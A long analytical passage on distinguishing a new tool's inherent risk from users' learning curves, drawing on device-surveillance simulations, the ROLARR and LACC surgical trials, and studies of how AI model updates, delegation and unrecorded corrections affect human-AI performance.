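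One way around this is to put the learning effect into the baseline and leave the tool effect out. The old tool's odds multiplied by 1.53 give an expected risk of 3.0% for beginners:

| Baseline for beginners | Expected risk | Scores over 100 uses with six incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Old tool | 2% | +2.2 |
| Old tool and learning effect | 3.0% | +1.2 |
| New tool and learning effect | 6% | −1.7 |

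The middle chart adjusts for the incidents that inexperience explains, but not for those that the tool explains. Its baseline returns to 2% after 100 uses. If experienced users then have four incidents per 100 uses, every 100 uses add about 0.8 to the total, and the chart keeps climbing towards an alarm. If the baseline were the new tool's own incident rate of 4%, the same results would subtract 1.1.

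But the middle chart needs a trustworthy estimate of the learning effect. If everyone started on the same day, the organisation doesn't have one, and the only curve it can fit will hide a bad tool. It should then take the estimate from elsewhere, or at least also run a chart against the old tool's risk. Some of that chart's alarms will turn out to be due to inexperience, but those incidents still harmed people, so someone should investigate them.

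### Tests on simulated patients

Nobody knows the true tool effect in a hospital's records, so researchers have tested joint models on artificial data, where they set the true effect themselves. Davis and colleagues built a program that creates institutions, doctors and patients, and bases the patients' combinations of characteristics on real hospital records. Either all the doctors are available from the start, or half start in the first year and the rest in later years. The program then assigns each patient to a new treatment or a reference treatment, with a probability that can depend on the patient's characteristics.

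Next, the program calculates three separate risks. The first, $p_\text{pt}$, comes from the patient's condition and the treatment. The second, $p_\text{prov}$, comes from the doctor's inexperience with that treatment, and the third, $p_\text{inst}$, from the institution's. The risks due to inexperience shrink towards zero with each case, along a curve that the user chooses. The program treats the three as independent, so a patient escapes harm only by escaping all of them:

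$$p_\text{event} = 1 - (1-p_\text{pt})(1-p_\text{prov})(1-p_\text{inst})$$

Risks of 4%, 2% and 0.5% combine to give an overall risk of 6.4%. Finally, the program can make the data messier by switching some outcomes at random, deleting some values, and leaving out some of the characteristics that affected the risk.

In the program's formula, a doctor's inexperience adds roughly the same amount of risk for most patients, whereas in the joint model it multiplies the odds. In the earlier example of a difficult case, where the risk is 34% with an experienced doctor, the risk with a beginner would be about 35% in the program and 44% in the joint model. This mismatch makes the test fairer, since real learning is unlikely to follow either formula exactly.

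Two studies by largely the same group then tried to recover the answers from simulated data of this kind, based on patients from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. In both, the analysts did not know how their colleagues had generated the data, so they could not keep adjusting the model until it produced the true curve. Every dataset contained a new device and a reference device.

Koola, Ramesh and colleagues, in *A machine learning framework to adjust for learning effects* (2025), used gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that builds many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. They used an RA-CUSUM to detect learning, estimated the additional incidents that came from inexperience, and adjusted for these when comparing the devices. Across 2,494 datasets, the method correctly identified whether there was any learning in 93.6% and whether the new device was less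 safe in 93.4%, so it got both right in at least 87%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true odds ratio in 94.7% of datasets, close to the expected 95%.

A comparison model that ignored learning did significantly worse. The earlier numbers can illustrate why. Suppose that experienced users have a 2% risk with either the new device or the old one, but beginners have a 3% risk with the new device. If beginners account for half of the new device's uses, its overall odds ratio relative to the old device is about 1.26. In a large enough dataset, this difference would be statistically clear, and a model without a learning term would make the new device look dangerous.

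Koola and colleagues also report that the method raised no false alarms when they counted only device effects large enough to matter clinically. This is weak evidence on its own, because a high enough threshold will always eliminate false alarms, and the share of unsafe devices that the method detected varied with the threshold.

In *A Statistical Framework to Detect and Quantify Operator-Learning Curves*, Ssemaganda, Davis and colleagues (2025) used generalised additive models, which are regressions that can follow a smooth curve of any shape. Across 2,483 datasets, they detected learning in 90% of those that had it (sensitivity) and correctly found none in 88% of those without it (specificity). The estimated learning curve was close enough to the true one in 81% of the datasets where they detected learning and estimated a curve.

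The method is less reliable when it reports no learning. Of the 2,483 datasets, 2,291 had a learning effect and 192 did not. The method missed the effect in 226 of the 2,291 and correctly reported no learning in about 169 of the 192, so its reports of no learning were wrong more than half the time. This is partly because learning was so common in the simulations, but it may be just as common with real tools. A negative result therefore does not show that an organisation's users have nothing left to learn.

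The datasets were also large, with a median of 218,000 cases. The national StarClose registry collected 107,710 procedures in two years, which would place it in the smallest quarter of these simulations. A popular AI tool could pass 218,000 uses quickly, but fitting the model requires a reliable record of each outcome. Smaller samples can be enough for simpler tasks. Davis and colleagues generated 38,988 datasets with an average of 4,798 patients, and estimated the tool effect with a regression that included the right patient characteristics. They could reliably distinguish an odds ratio of 2.0 from no effect with more than about 1,000 patients, but needed more than 5,000 for an odds ratio of 1.5.

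The simulations leave out some of the hardest parts of the problem. Davis and colleagues' program assigns patients to doctors at random, whereas in Jinno's hospital experienced doctors took the difficult cases. In the program's outcome formula, only learning makes risk change over calendar time. Both studies always include a reference device, so they cannot show what happens when an organisation replaces its old tool overnight. Davis and colleagues expect methods to perform somewhat worse on real data.

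### Evidence from real registries

Ssemaganda and colleagues call for validation on real clinical data, which neither study provides. Studies using the large American registries have so far estimated the tool effect and the learning effect separately.

The StarClose study estimated a learning curve without comparing devices. The rate of success without complications rose from 93% to 97% over two years, improving rapidly at first, then declining, then recovering to a slower, steady improvement. Resnic and colleagues think the decline came from changes in patient selection and from new operators starting to use the device. In every learning curve built into Davis's program, outcomes only improve with experience. A model that assumed this would have had to attribute the decline in StarClose's results to something else, and the device would have been an obvious candidate.

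*Impact of early surveillance on safety signal identification* (2020) did the reverse, comparing the Mynx, another device for closing the artery, with alternative devices in similar patients from the same registry. Complications occurred in 1.20% of Mynx patients and 0.73% of the others. The relative risk was 1.63, with a confidence interval of 1.50 to 1.79, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The safety alert came after 15 months of surveillance, a year earlier than it would have without older records from the registry.

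The comparison matched patients but did not account for their doctors' experience. The American College of Cardiology's *NCDR Study Looks at Safety of Vascular-Closure Device* (2017) says the researchers who first reported the Mynx result acknowledged that such devices have a learning curve, and that doctors may have chosen this one for arteries that looked harder to close. The alarm persisted until the study ended, after more than four years of data. This is some evidence that inexperience was not the whole explanation, but it is not conclusive because more doctors may have started using the device throughout that period.

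A registry doesn't record the true tool effect, but researchers can still test a joint model by its predictions. They could fit the model to the first year of records for a device such as the Mynx, predict the complication rate for doctors who have used it several hundred times, and check that prediction against later years of the registry.

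## Two surgical trials in which learning was in dispute

A randomised trial, unlike a registry, assigns treatments by chance. This makes the patients comparable, but it doesn't make the surgeons equally practised in both treatments. For this reason, learning became an issue in two large trials of cancer surgery. In ROLARR, a new technique showed no clear benefit, but an analysis of the surgeons' experience suggested a benefit when surgeons had enough practice. In LACC, more women died after the newer technique than after the old one, and supporters of the newer technique blamed surgeons' inexperience, with much weaker evidence than in ROLARR.

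### A benefit that grew with practice

ROLARR compared laparoscopic and robotic surgery for removing rectal cancers. Both use small cuts, but the surgeon holds the long instruments directly in laparoscopic surgery and controls them from a console in robotic surgery. The main outcome was conversion, which means switching to open abdominal surgery partway through the operation. The researchers treated conversion as a sign of how difficult the operation was.

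*Exploring and adjusting for potential learning effects in ROLARR* (Corrigan, Marshall and colleagues, 2018) reports that the trial tried to exclude beginners by requiring surgeons to have done at least 30 minimally invasive rectal cancer operations, including at least 10 laparoscopic and 10 robotic. Ten robotic operations is a low bar, but there was little evidence on how long surgeons took to learn to use the robot, and a stricter rule would have left fewer surgeons to recruit patients.

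Each surgeon performed both operations, and randomisation balanced the two among that surgeon's patients. A surgeon's general skill therefore affected both groups about equally, as did any change at the hospital over time. Surgeons converted 28 of 230 laparoscopic operations (12.2%) and 19 of 236 robotic ones (8.1%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 1.21). The researchers had decided beforehand that the smallest worthwhile benefit was halving the odds, and the interval includes both that benefit and no benefit.

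To measure experience, Corrigan and colleagues asked each surgeon for a count of previous operations of each kind before the first trial patient, and then for an update about every three months that included operations outside the trial. They spread the operations in each update evenly over the days it covered. For example, if a surgeon had done 56 robotic operations by the end of June and did one more by the end of September, the surgeon would be counted as having done 56.9 before operating on a patient on 24 September, 86 days into that 92-day period.

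The regression was a version of the joint model, with extra terms called interactions. These let robotic experience have one effect on robotic operations and a different effect on laparoscopic ones, and did the same for laparoscopic experience. For the shape of each curve, the researchers tried eight formulas and kept the combination that fitted best. Robotic experience entered as a logarithm. From the published estimates, the odds ratio for a surgeon with $n$ previous robotic operations is roughly

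$$\text{OR}(n) \approx 0.40 \times \left(\frac{n}{68}\right)^{-1.08}$$

where 68 is the average robotic experience in the trial. Each doubling of experience cuts the odds ratio by about half. The last column below applies the odds ratios to the trial's 12.2% conversion rate for laparoscopic surgery:

| Previous robotic operations | Odds ratio, robotic against laparoscopic | 95% confidence interval | Implied conversion rate with the robot |
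|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.43 to 2.17 | 11.9% |
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.27 to 1.18 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.08 to 0.84 | 3.6% |

These figures are consistent with the main result. The curve reaches 0.61 at about 46 operations, and the median patient's surgeon had done just under 50. Corrigan and colleagues conclude that learning would have "confounded" the trial without their adjustment, but that conclusion is too strong. Each surgeon did both operations, so 0.61 is a fair estimate of the robot's effect when used by the surgeons who took part, though a poor estimate of the tool effect because many of them were still learning.

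The laparoscopic operations also helped test whether the surgeons with the most robotic experience were simply better surgeons or had treated easier patients. If so, they should have converted fewer of their laparoscopic operations as well, but robotic experience made no noticeable difference to how often those operations were converted. A hospital that recorded only its robotic operations could not have ruled out these explanations.

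### Nineteen robotic conversions

The learning analysis relies on 47 conversions, 19 of them in robotic operations. Even at 100 previous operations, the interval runs from about a 16% reduction in the odds to more than a 90% reduction, and it includes the overall estimate of 0.61. The evidence that the odds ratio changes with experience is only just statistically significant (p = 0.042), and the p-value is not adjusted for the 64 combinations of curve shapes the researchers could choose from.

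Individual patients had a large influence on the estimates. Two surgeons with a great deal of robotic experience and little laparoscopic experience treated 49 patients and converted only one operation. In the full analysis, each 2.7-fold increase in robotic experience multiplied the odds ratio by 0.34. Without the patient whose operation was converted, the figure was 0.25. Corrigan and colleagues got very similar estimates when they left out every patient whose surgeon was in the top quarter for either kind of experience. This suggests that a few unusual surgeons did not create the pattern, but the exclusion removed nearly all the direct evidence about surgeons with more than 100 robotic operations.

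The surgeons reported their own counts of robotic operations. Careless counting would probably weaken a learning effect more than create one. A bigger problem is that experience was not randomised. Surgeons who found the robot easy presumably used it more, so a high count may partly reflect aptitude. The model allowed each surgeon a different overall conversion rate but assumed that they all had the same learning curve. When the researchers tried to let the curves differ, the software could not fit the model. The odds ratio of 0.27 may therefore describe the kind of surgeon who goes on to do 100 robotic operations, and a typical surgeon might never improve that much.

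The logarithmic curve has no plateau either. It implies an odds ratio of about 3 at the entry minimum of 10 robotic operations and an implausible 0.02 at 1,000. Conversion is also an imperfect outcome, because the surgeon decided when to convert and knew which technique the patient had been assigned. A surgeon who had spent years using the robot might persist with it for longer, which would lower the conversion rate without helping the patient.

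ROLARR's main result probably underestimates, by an unknown amount, what the robot can do for experienced surgeons. Critics of LACC wanted to draw a similar conclusion from a much worse result.

### More deaths after keyhole surgery

LACC compared open and keyhole radical hysterectomy, an operation for early cervical cancer that removes the womb, the cervix and some surrounding tissue. Many surgeons had already switched to keyhole surgery, and observational studies had found similar survival with both methods. The trial was meant to confirm that keyhole surgery was at most 7.2 percentage points worse on the main measure, disease-free survival, which is the share of women who were alive and whose cancer had not returned.

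Recruitment began in 2008 and was slow. According to Salehi and Falconer (2025), in *Final survival analysis from the LACC trial defines the current standard*, the trial stopped early in 2017, with 631 of the planned 740 women, because more of them were dying after keyhole surgery. Ramirez and Coleman (2024), in *LACC Trial*, give the final survival figures after 4.5 years. The hazard ratios compare how quickly events occurred in the two groups:

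| | Keyhole (319 women) | Open (312 women) | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease-free survival | 85.0% | 96.0% | 3.91 (2.02 to 7.58) |
| Overall survival | 90.6% | 96.2% | 2.71 (1.32 to 5.59) |

Salehi and Falconer count 37 recurrences and 28 deaths after keyhole surgery, and 11 recurrences and 10 deaths after open surgery. The numbers are small, but even the lower end of the first interval is a doubling.

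The researchers planned the trial expecting 90% disease-free survival with open surgery. Disease-free survival was six points higher than this in the open group and five points lower in the keyhole group. OBG Management's *Minimally invasive surgery for cervical cancer* (2019) reports an argument that the gap may be due more to unusually good open results than to poor keyhole ones. This is a weak defence of keyhole surgery because the women were assigned to the groups at random, so if they had unusually low-risk cancers, the keyhole group should have benefited too.

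### The case for inexperience

The most direct criticism came from 22 doctors, most of them at European and American hospitals. In *The LACC Trial and Minimally Invasive Surgery in Cervical Cancer*, Vergote, Magrina and colleagues (2019) argued that randomisation "does nothing to compensate for differences in surgical proficiency". To take part, a surgeon had to document 10 keyhole radical hysterectomies and submit two unedited videos for a trial committee to judge. Vergote and colleagues called this check subjective and pointed out that some of the surgeons had no specialist training in gynaecological cancer. Salehi and Falconer add that the trial did not similarly check skill in open surgery, although this omission could have harmed either group.

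Vergote and colleagues also noted that all 34 recurrences in the first report came from 14 of the 33 centres. Most of this clustering can be explained without supposing that a few centres had poor surgeons. If the recurrences had fallen at random on 33 centres of equal size, about 12 centres would have had none. In fact 19 had none, but more than 12 would be expected because the centres were far from equal in size, with 14 of them enrolling 71% of the women.

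Vergote and colleagues also observe that surgeons removed similar numbers of lymph nodes in the two groups, and left cancer at the edge of the removed vaginal tissue about equally often. This counts somewhat against their explanation, because poor keyhole technique might well have shown up in these measures. They point out that nobody measured how much tissue the surgeons removed from beside the womb. That is a fair point, but it leaves their explanation without direct support from the trial.

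Better evidence for a learning effect came later, in *The influence of learning curve of robot-assisted laparoscopy on oncological outcomes* (Baeten et al., 2020). The study followed 165 women who had robotic surgery with one Dutch surgical team between 2007 and 2017. Baeten and colleagues used a risk-adjusted cumulative sum (RA-CUSUM) of recurrences to divide the series into a learning phase of 61 operations and an experienced phase of 104. Five-year disease-free survival was 80.2% in the learning phase and 91.1% in the experienced phase. If the learning phase was equally long for surgeons in LACC, one who had just met the trial's entry requirement would have had about 50 operations left in it.

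The difference between the phases is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers used the same recurrences to choose where the learning phase ended and to test whether the phases differed. Searching for the best place to split a series makes a difference more likely to appear, so the reported p-value of 0.040 is too low. The percentages imply only about 12 events in the learning phase and 9 afterwards. Because the study followed a single team, experience and calendar time also increased together. Falconer (2020), who trains surgeons for the robot's maker, Intuitive Surgical, found the study convincing in *The impact of surgical learning curve on survival* and noted that the team had made no specific changes to its practice over the period.

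*Increased Institutional Surgical Experience in Robot-Assisted Radical Hysterectomy* (Ekdahl, Wallin and colleagues, 2020) used more data, from 635 women at six Swedish hospitals, and counted experience by hospital. Among the 489 women who had surgery without further treatment, the cancer returned within two years in 9.3% of the 214 who were among a hospital's first 50 cases (about 20 women) and 3.6% of the 275 who were later cases (about 10 women).

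The Swedish researchers also chose their cutoff of 50 after looking at the data, and all the later cases came from the three busiest hospitals. But a regression that adjusted for hospital and did not use the cutoff also found fewer recurrences with experience. The hospitals started at different times, the first in 2005 and the sixth in 2014, which makes it easier to separate experience from calendar time. Early results seemed better at the hospitals that started last. Ekdahl and colleagues think surgeons at these hospitals learned from surgeons elsewhere, although a general improvement in care would produce the same pattern.

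Estimates from other studies of how long learning takes vary. The review *Learning Laparoscopic Radical Hysterectomy* cites one study that put the minimum at 13 operations for laparoscopic surgery and 21 for robotic surgery, and another in which surgeons needed 60 laparoscopic operations to reach acceptable survival. The second study also found that open surgery took 30 operations to learn, so it would have been reasonable to check the surgeons' experience in the open group too.

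### Are experienced surgeons as good as open surgery?

The Dutch and Swedish results make it likely that beginners do worse at this operation, but they do not show that keyhole surgery is as safe as open surgery once surgeons have learned it. In the earlier joint-model example, the new tool was still worse than the old one after users had learned it.

Baeten's team had no open-surgery group, but we can roughly compare its results with LACC's if we assume that the patients were similar, which they may not have been. If every keyhole surgeon in LACC had matched the Dutch team's experienced phase, disease-free survival would have risen from 85% to about 91%, still about five points below open surgery. On these figures, inexperience would explain a little over half of the gap.

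A national Swedish study by Alfonzo and colleagues, described by Ekdahl and colleagues, provides a more direct comparison. It covered 628 women who had robotic surgery and 236 who had open surgery between 2011 and 2017, when the main hospitals were past their first cases. Survival was no worse with robotic surgery after adjustment for tumour size and other differences. A Danish study of 1,125 women likewise found no increase in recurrence after hospitals adopted robotic surgery. This is the strongest evidence for the critics because it comes from fairly experienced hospitals and includes the old method for comparison.

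But the Swedish study's researchers calculated that it could have missed a difference in recurrence of up to 5.7 percentage points. They think it would have detected a gap as large as LACC's, and they are probably right. It might not have detected the five-point difference that remained in the rough calculation above.

The Swedish surgeons also operated differently from those in LACC. They never used a uterine manipulator, an instrument inserted through the cervix to move the womb, which some doctors suspect of spreading cancer cells. LACC's surgeons were free to use one. All the Swedish keyhole patients in this comparison had robotic surgery, while 84% of LACC's keyhole group had conventional laparoscopy. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the two kinds of keyhole surgery had similar results in LACC, but only 45 women there had robotic surgery. The good Swedish results could therefore be due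 largely to the robot or the technique rather than to practice.

If the manipulator is to blame, the harm in LACC belongs mostly to the tool effect, because practice would not remove it.

### Adjusting for surgeon volume in Ontario

*Impact of surgical approach on oncologic outcomes in women undergoing radical hysterectomy*, by Cusimano and colleagues, provided evidence against the critics. It used records of 958 women who had the operation in Ontario between 2006 and 2017, about half of them by keyhole surgery. Among the 534 women with stage IB cancer, which is more advanced than the microscopic stage IA, keyhole surgery was associated with roughly double the rate of death (hazard ratio 2.20, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.19) and of recurrence (1.97, 1.10 to 3.50), after adjustment for the surgeon's volume of work.

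Sarah Ferguson, one of the researchers, took this as an answer to LACC's critics. In The Cancer Letter's *Ontario study* (2019), she said it was "not true" that LACC's surgeons lacked experience, because the trial had "very experienced centers". Her own hospital was one of them. An experienced centre can still have inexperienced surgeons, so her statement is weaker evidence than the Ontario data.

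The adjustment's value as evidence depends on how the researchers measured volume. OBG Management explains that they counted the hysterectomies each surgeon had done by the same approach in the previous year, and separately the hysterectomies for cervical cancer in the previous two years. Volume did not affect death or recurrence among women with stage IB cancer in any of several analyses of these counts. If inexperience were the main cause of the harm, busier surgeons should have had at least somewhat better results.

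However, recent volume is not the same as experience. The approach-specific count included simple hysterectomies, which are easier, so a surgeon could have a high count and still be new to the radical operation. The study also included only 475 keyhole operations over about 11 years, or 43 a year for the whole province. A surgeon who did a tenth of them would have needed about 14 years to reach the 61 operations in the Dutch learning phase. If 61 is roughly right, few of Ontario's surgeons had finished learning, so adjusting for volume mostly compared surgeons who were still learning.

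Similar doubts apply to American data. A national study by Melamed and colleagues also found worse survival after keyhole surgery, but Ekdahl and colleagues report that its 978 robotic operations were spread across 357 hospitals, an average of fewer than three each. These studies are good evidence that keyhole surgery, as surgeons then practised it, was harming women. For a woman deciding on an operation at one of these hospitals, it hardly matters whether the surgeon or the technique is responsible for the harm.

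### A test for learning explanations

If inexperience is to blame for a new tool's bad results, operators who have finished learning should do at least as well with the new tool as with the old one. Improvement with practice is not enough to show this, because operators could improve and still do worse than they did with the old tool.

The data must also be able to show that the prediction is wrong, so the definition of "experienced" must be fixed before anyone sees the results. LACC required its surgeons to have done 10 previous operations. If critics can reject that number and ask for 61, then ask for 100 when surgeons with 61 also do badly, no result could count against their explanation.

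*The Impact of Surgical Practice on Oncological Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Radical Hysterectomy*, a study of a Spanish registry, fails this requirement in another way. It divided hospitals into those with recurrence rates below 10% and those above 10%, found more recurrences in the second group after adjusting for patients' characteristics, and attributed the difference to surgical practice. Because it had grouped the hospitals by recurrence rate, it was almost certain to find a difference, even if all the hospitals were equally good and some had been unlucky.

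A comparison also needs enough outcomes from experienced operators. Suppose the true rates of disease-free survival are 91.1% for experienced keyhole surgeons and 96.0% for open surgeons. A trial would need about 390 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Baeten's experienced phase had 104 women in total. A study of that size could easily show "no significant difference" from open surgery even if keyhole surgery caused twice as many recurrences.

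ROLARR does better on this test, because the analysis would have shown if experience made no difference to the odds ratio. About a quarter of the patients had surgeons who had done more than 100 robotic operations, and the same surgeons' laparoscopic results served as the comparison. The weakness of the analysis is the small number of conversions. The learning explanation for LACC has not passed the test, but nobody has refuted it either. Until someone settles the matter, the trial is a good reason to prefer open surgery.

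### What RACC and ROCC can settle

Two newer trials compare robotic surgery with open surgery for early cervical cancer, and both set standards for the surgeons. RACC, a European trial that Falconer leads, accepts only hospitals that have had a robotic surgery unit for at least three years and do at least 10 radical hysterectomies a year. Its organisers also review each hospital's surgical and pathology reports and check the surgeons' skill in both operations.

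RACC has randomised 900 women, and its first results appeared in October 2026. *Similar recovery after robot-assisted and open surgery for cervical cancer* (Karolinska Institutet, 2026) reports that complications during the operation, mostly minor, occurred in 5.7% of robotic patients and 10.0% of open-surgery patients. Rates of later complications within 30 days were almost equal, at 33.4% and 34.8%. These figures are not relevant to the dispute about LACC, which also found no difference in early complications. The researchers are still following the women for recurrence, the main outcome, and will report it separately.

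ROCC, a North American trial, is at an earlier stage. Leitao and Walker's *ROCC/GOG-3043* (2025) describes a plan to randomise 840 women and compare disease-free survival after three years. The trial has criteria for surgeons, and safety analyses are due after 370 and 640 women have joined. The GOG Foundation's registry entry, *A Trial of Robotic Versus Open Hysterectomy Surgery in Cervix Cancer*, lists the trial as still recruiting, with completion expected in August 2028.

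A bad result for robotic surgery would be more informative than a good one. If it leads to clearly more recurrences in RACC, it will be hard to blame inexperienced surgeons. If it does as well as open surgery, there will be several possible reasons, because RACC and ROCC changed more than the surgeons' experience. Both use the robot instead of conventional laparoscopy and ban the uterine manipulator, and ROCC also requires surgeons to contain the tumour so that it cannot shed cells into the abdomen. Robotic surgery could also be a few percentage points worse than open surgery and still count as non-inferior, because the margin is 7.5 points in RACC and 7 in ROCC.

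To measure how much of any improvement comes from practice, the researchers would need to relate each woman's outcome to her surgeon's previous experience, as Corrigan and colleagues did. A Chinese trial with a planned 1,158 women may be better placed to do this. Its organisers intend to collect at least 100 consecutive earlier cases to examine the surgeons' skills and learning curves. Like LACC, it allows both conventional laparoscopy and the manipulator.

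## What changes when the tool is an AI model

A surgical robot stays much the same while a surgeon learns to use it, but an AI model may change several times while its users are still learning. Users also choose which tasks to give the model, and they correct many of its errors before anyone counts them, whereas a patient's death is recorded whoever was at fault. This makes it harder to separate the tool effect from the learning effect.

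### Updates that undo learning

Users of an AI tool gradually learn where it fails, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. The idea comes from *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), which gives the hypothetical example of a doctor using a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. The model is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a model that is right 98% of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients, so the doctor now trusts the model where it fails.

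The team tested this with a game in which online workers judged 150 objects with the help of a simulated AI called Marvin. Accepting Marvin's verdict earned a worker 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. The worker could instead press a button that always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every verdict would also earn nothing on average. To make money, a worker had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

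Halfway through, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some workers the update only removed errors, so that Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares, for example. These workers did better than they would have without the update. For others the update also introduced new errors, and they did worse than they would have without it because they had to learn Marvin's weaknesses again.

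The payoffs explain why. A worker who knows exactly where the original Marvin fails accepts the other 80% of its verdicts and earns 3.2 cents per object. Suppose an update fixes all the old errors but introduces errors on a different 15% of objects. A worker who carries on as before presses the button unnecessarily for the old 20% and accepts all the new errors, so earnings fall to 0.2 cents per object. Once the worker has learned the new pattern, they rise to 3.4 cents. Compared with using the original Marvin, the worker loses 3 cents on each object judged with outdated knowledge and gains 0.2 cents on each object judged with the new knowledge, so making up for one loss takes 15 objects. If the next update arrives before the worker has recovered the losses, the worker would have been better off with the original Marvin.

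Incident rates can rise even when a model makes fewer errors. If an update cuts a model's error rate from 2% to 1%, but users who caught 90% of the old errors catch fewer than 80% of the new ones, more errors will go uncaught than before.

Bansal and colleagues propose a compatibility score to warn developers of this:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version gets right}}$$

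One study trained models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second version always performed better overall, but scores for the overlap between the two versions ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. A model trained on 200 examples is crude, so successive versions of a mature product probably have more in common.

With accurate models, though, a high score can be falsely reassuring. In the doctor's case, even if all the new model's errors were new, it would still get right 93 of the 95 cases in every hundred that the old model got right, for a score of 0.98. (The score would be 0 only if the new model failed on every case the old one got right, not, as the paper says, whenever all the errors are new.) The share of the new model's errors that the old one did not make would be more useful to users, and here it could be 100%. Developers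 can reduce new errors by penalising them during training, which in the team's experiments lowered accuracy only slightly, up to a point.

More recent work describes similar behaviour. According to *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), joint performance drops after an update and recovers as users revise their understanding of the model. It adds that users may defer to a new version because they assume it is better. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites one study in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse, and another in which simply announcing an update helped repair trust after failures. Such an announcement could do harm if the new version doesn't deserve the trust.

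*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) showed that, even without an update, the more accurate of two models can lead to worse results when people work with it. Extra accuracy helps little in cases where the user would have overruled the model anyway. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) examined seven medical studies and found that people and AI together did better than either alone in three. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than unaided people, but people didn't correct its errors well enough for the combination to outperform the AI alone.

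### Splitting an improvement between model and user

Users may also have to learn before they can benefit from a better model. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. They asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture by describing it to an image generator, making at least ten attempts each. Some people used DALL-E 2 and others the newer DALL-E 3, without knowing which they had.

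People using DALL-E 3 produced closer matches than people using DALL-E 2. To find out why, the team ran the descriptions written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3. The model change alone accounted for 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from people writing different descriptions once they saw what the better model could do. A third group used DALL-E 3 with a feature that automatically rewrote their descriptions, which reduced DALL-E 3's advantage by 58%.

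An organisation that tests an update only on saved requests will miss whatever its users gain by adapting. But the participants in the experiment saw the result of each attempt immediately, and none of them switched from one model to the other. The experiment therefore does not show how long someone used to the old model would take to adjust, or whether people would adapt as easily when errors are hard to see.

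A model's test results can also change because the cases have changed. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, address this for medical devices whose developers retrain them periodically and update the test data at the same time. The team, from the FDA, writes $S(M|D)$ for the score of model $M$ on dataset $D$, and defines two quantities for each update:

$$\text{learning} = S(M_\text{new}|D_\text{new}) - S(M_\text{old}|D_\text{new})$$

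$$\text{potential} = S(M_\text{old}|D_\text{old}) - S(M_\text{old}|D_\text{new})$$

"Learning" here means improvement in the model, not in its users. Potential is how much harder the new data are for the old model. The change in the headline score is learning minus potential. If a score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the model may have improved by 0.2 on equally hard data, or the data may have become easier while the model stayed the same. A third measure, retention, is used to check whether the new model has got worse at cases the old one could handle. It averages the new model's scores on earlier datasets, with more weight on recent ones.

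Burgon and colleagues tried this on a model that classified X-rays while the mix of patients changed. In one simulation, the model's best score came at the step with the lowest potential, which suggests that easier data contributed more than a better model. In another, they froze most of the model so that it could barely adapt. Its learning fell short of its potential at every step, and its score declined.

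The method does not cover users. Extending it to them would be difficult because it relies on a developer keeping the old model and running it on new data, and nobody can keep a copy of an inexperienced user. Saved requests, like those in the DALL-E experiment, preserve part of how people used to behave, but they can't show how those people would have checked the new model's answers.

### Users who delegate harder work

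People give an AI tool different work as they come to trust it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, a tool that writes, edits and runs software. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. The estimated freelance price of the average session's work rose by 27%. Most of that rise came from higher-value tasks within the same kinds of work rather than from the shift between kinds, as the estimated value of fixing tasks rose by 32% and that of building tasks by 43%.

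These figures compare everyone who used the tool in October with everyone who used it in April, so they do not show that any individual became more ambitious. New users may have brought different work, and the models also improved. Anthropic's survey of Claude conversations in February 2026 provides slightly better evidence of individual change. The education needed to understand a user's requests was almost a year higher for each year since the user had signed up, but this also compares different people. The Decoder, reporting on another Anthropic study, says that new users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and that users give it more freedom as they gain experience. The likely reasons include growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product.

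As with surgeons, taking on harder cases can hide learning. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude's success rate fell as tasks got longer. Users who get better at catching errors but also delegate longer tasks may therefore appear to have learned nothing.

Risk adjustment can correct for some of this, but AI adds another problem because people use it for work they would not otherwise have done. Epoch AI notes that without AI, software engineers would build less or build differently. Such tasks have no earlier incident rate to compare against, so the tool effect has no clear meaning for them. An organisation can limit the comparison to tasks that people did before, but these may become a shrinking share of the tool's use.

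### Errors that leave no record

When a user fixes an AI model's error, the finished work may show no sign of it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, with 16 programmers working on large software projects. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. All of them said they had to modify its code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. Yet the projects had such strict standards that finished code rarely contained mistakes, so the AI would have seemed almost flawless to anyone who judged it by that code.

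Counting rejected suggestions would not give the model's error rate either. Programmers reject code that works but doesn't suit the project, and accept flawed code they plan to fix. Approvals can be even less informative if people give them out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the tool's requests for permission.

The recorded errors are also a biased sample. Suppose a model makes 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and users catch 95 of the obvious ones and 30 of the subtle ones. The incident log, which contains only the errors users miss, will show 5 obvious errors and 70 subtle ones. A developer working from the log would think that subtle errors were 93% of the problem when they are half of it, and might release an update that makes fewer subtle errors but more obvious ones. That update might help experienced users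 but hurt new users, who miss more of the obvious errors.

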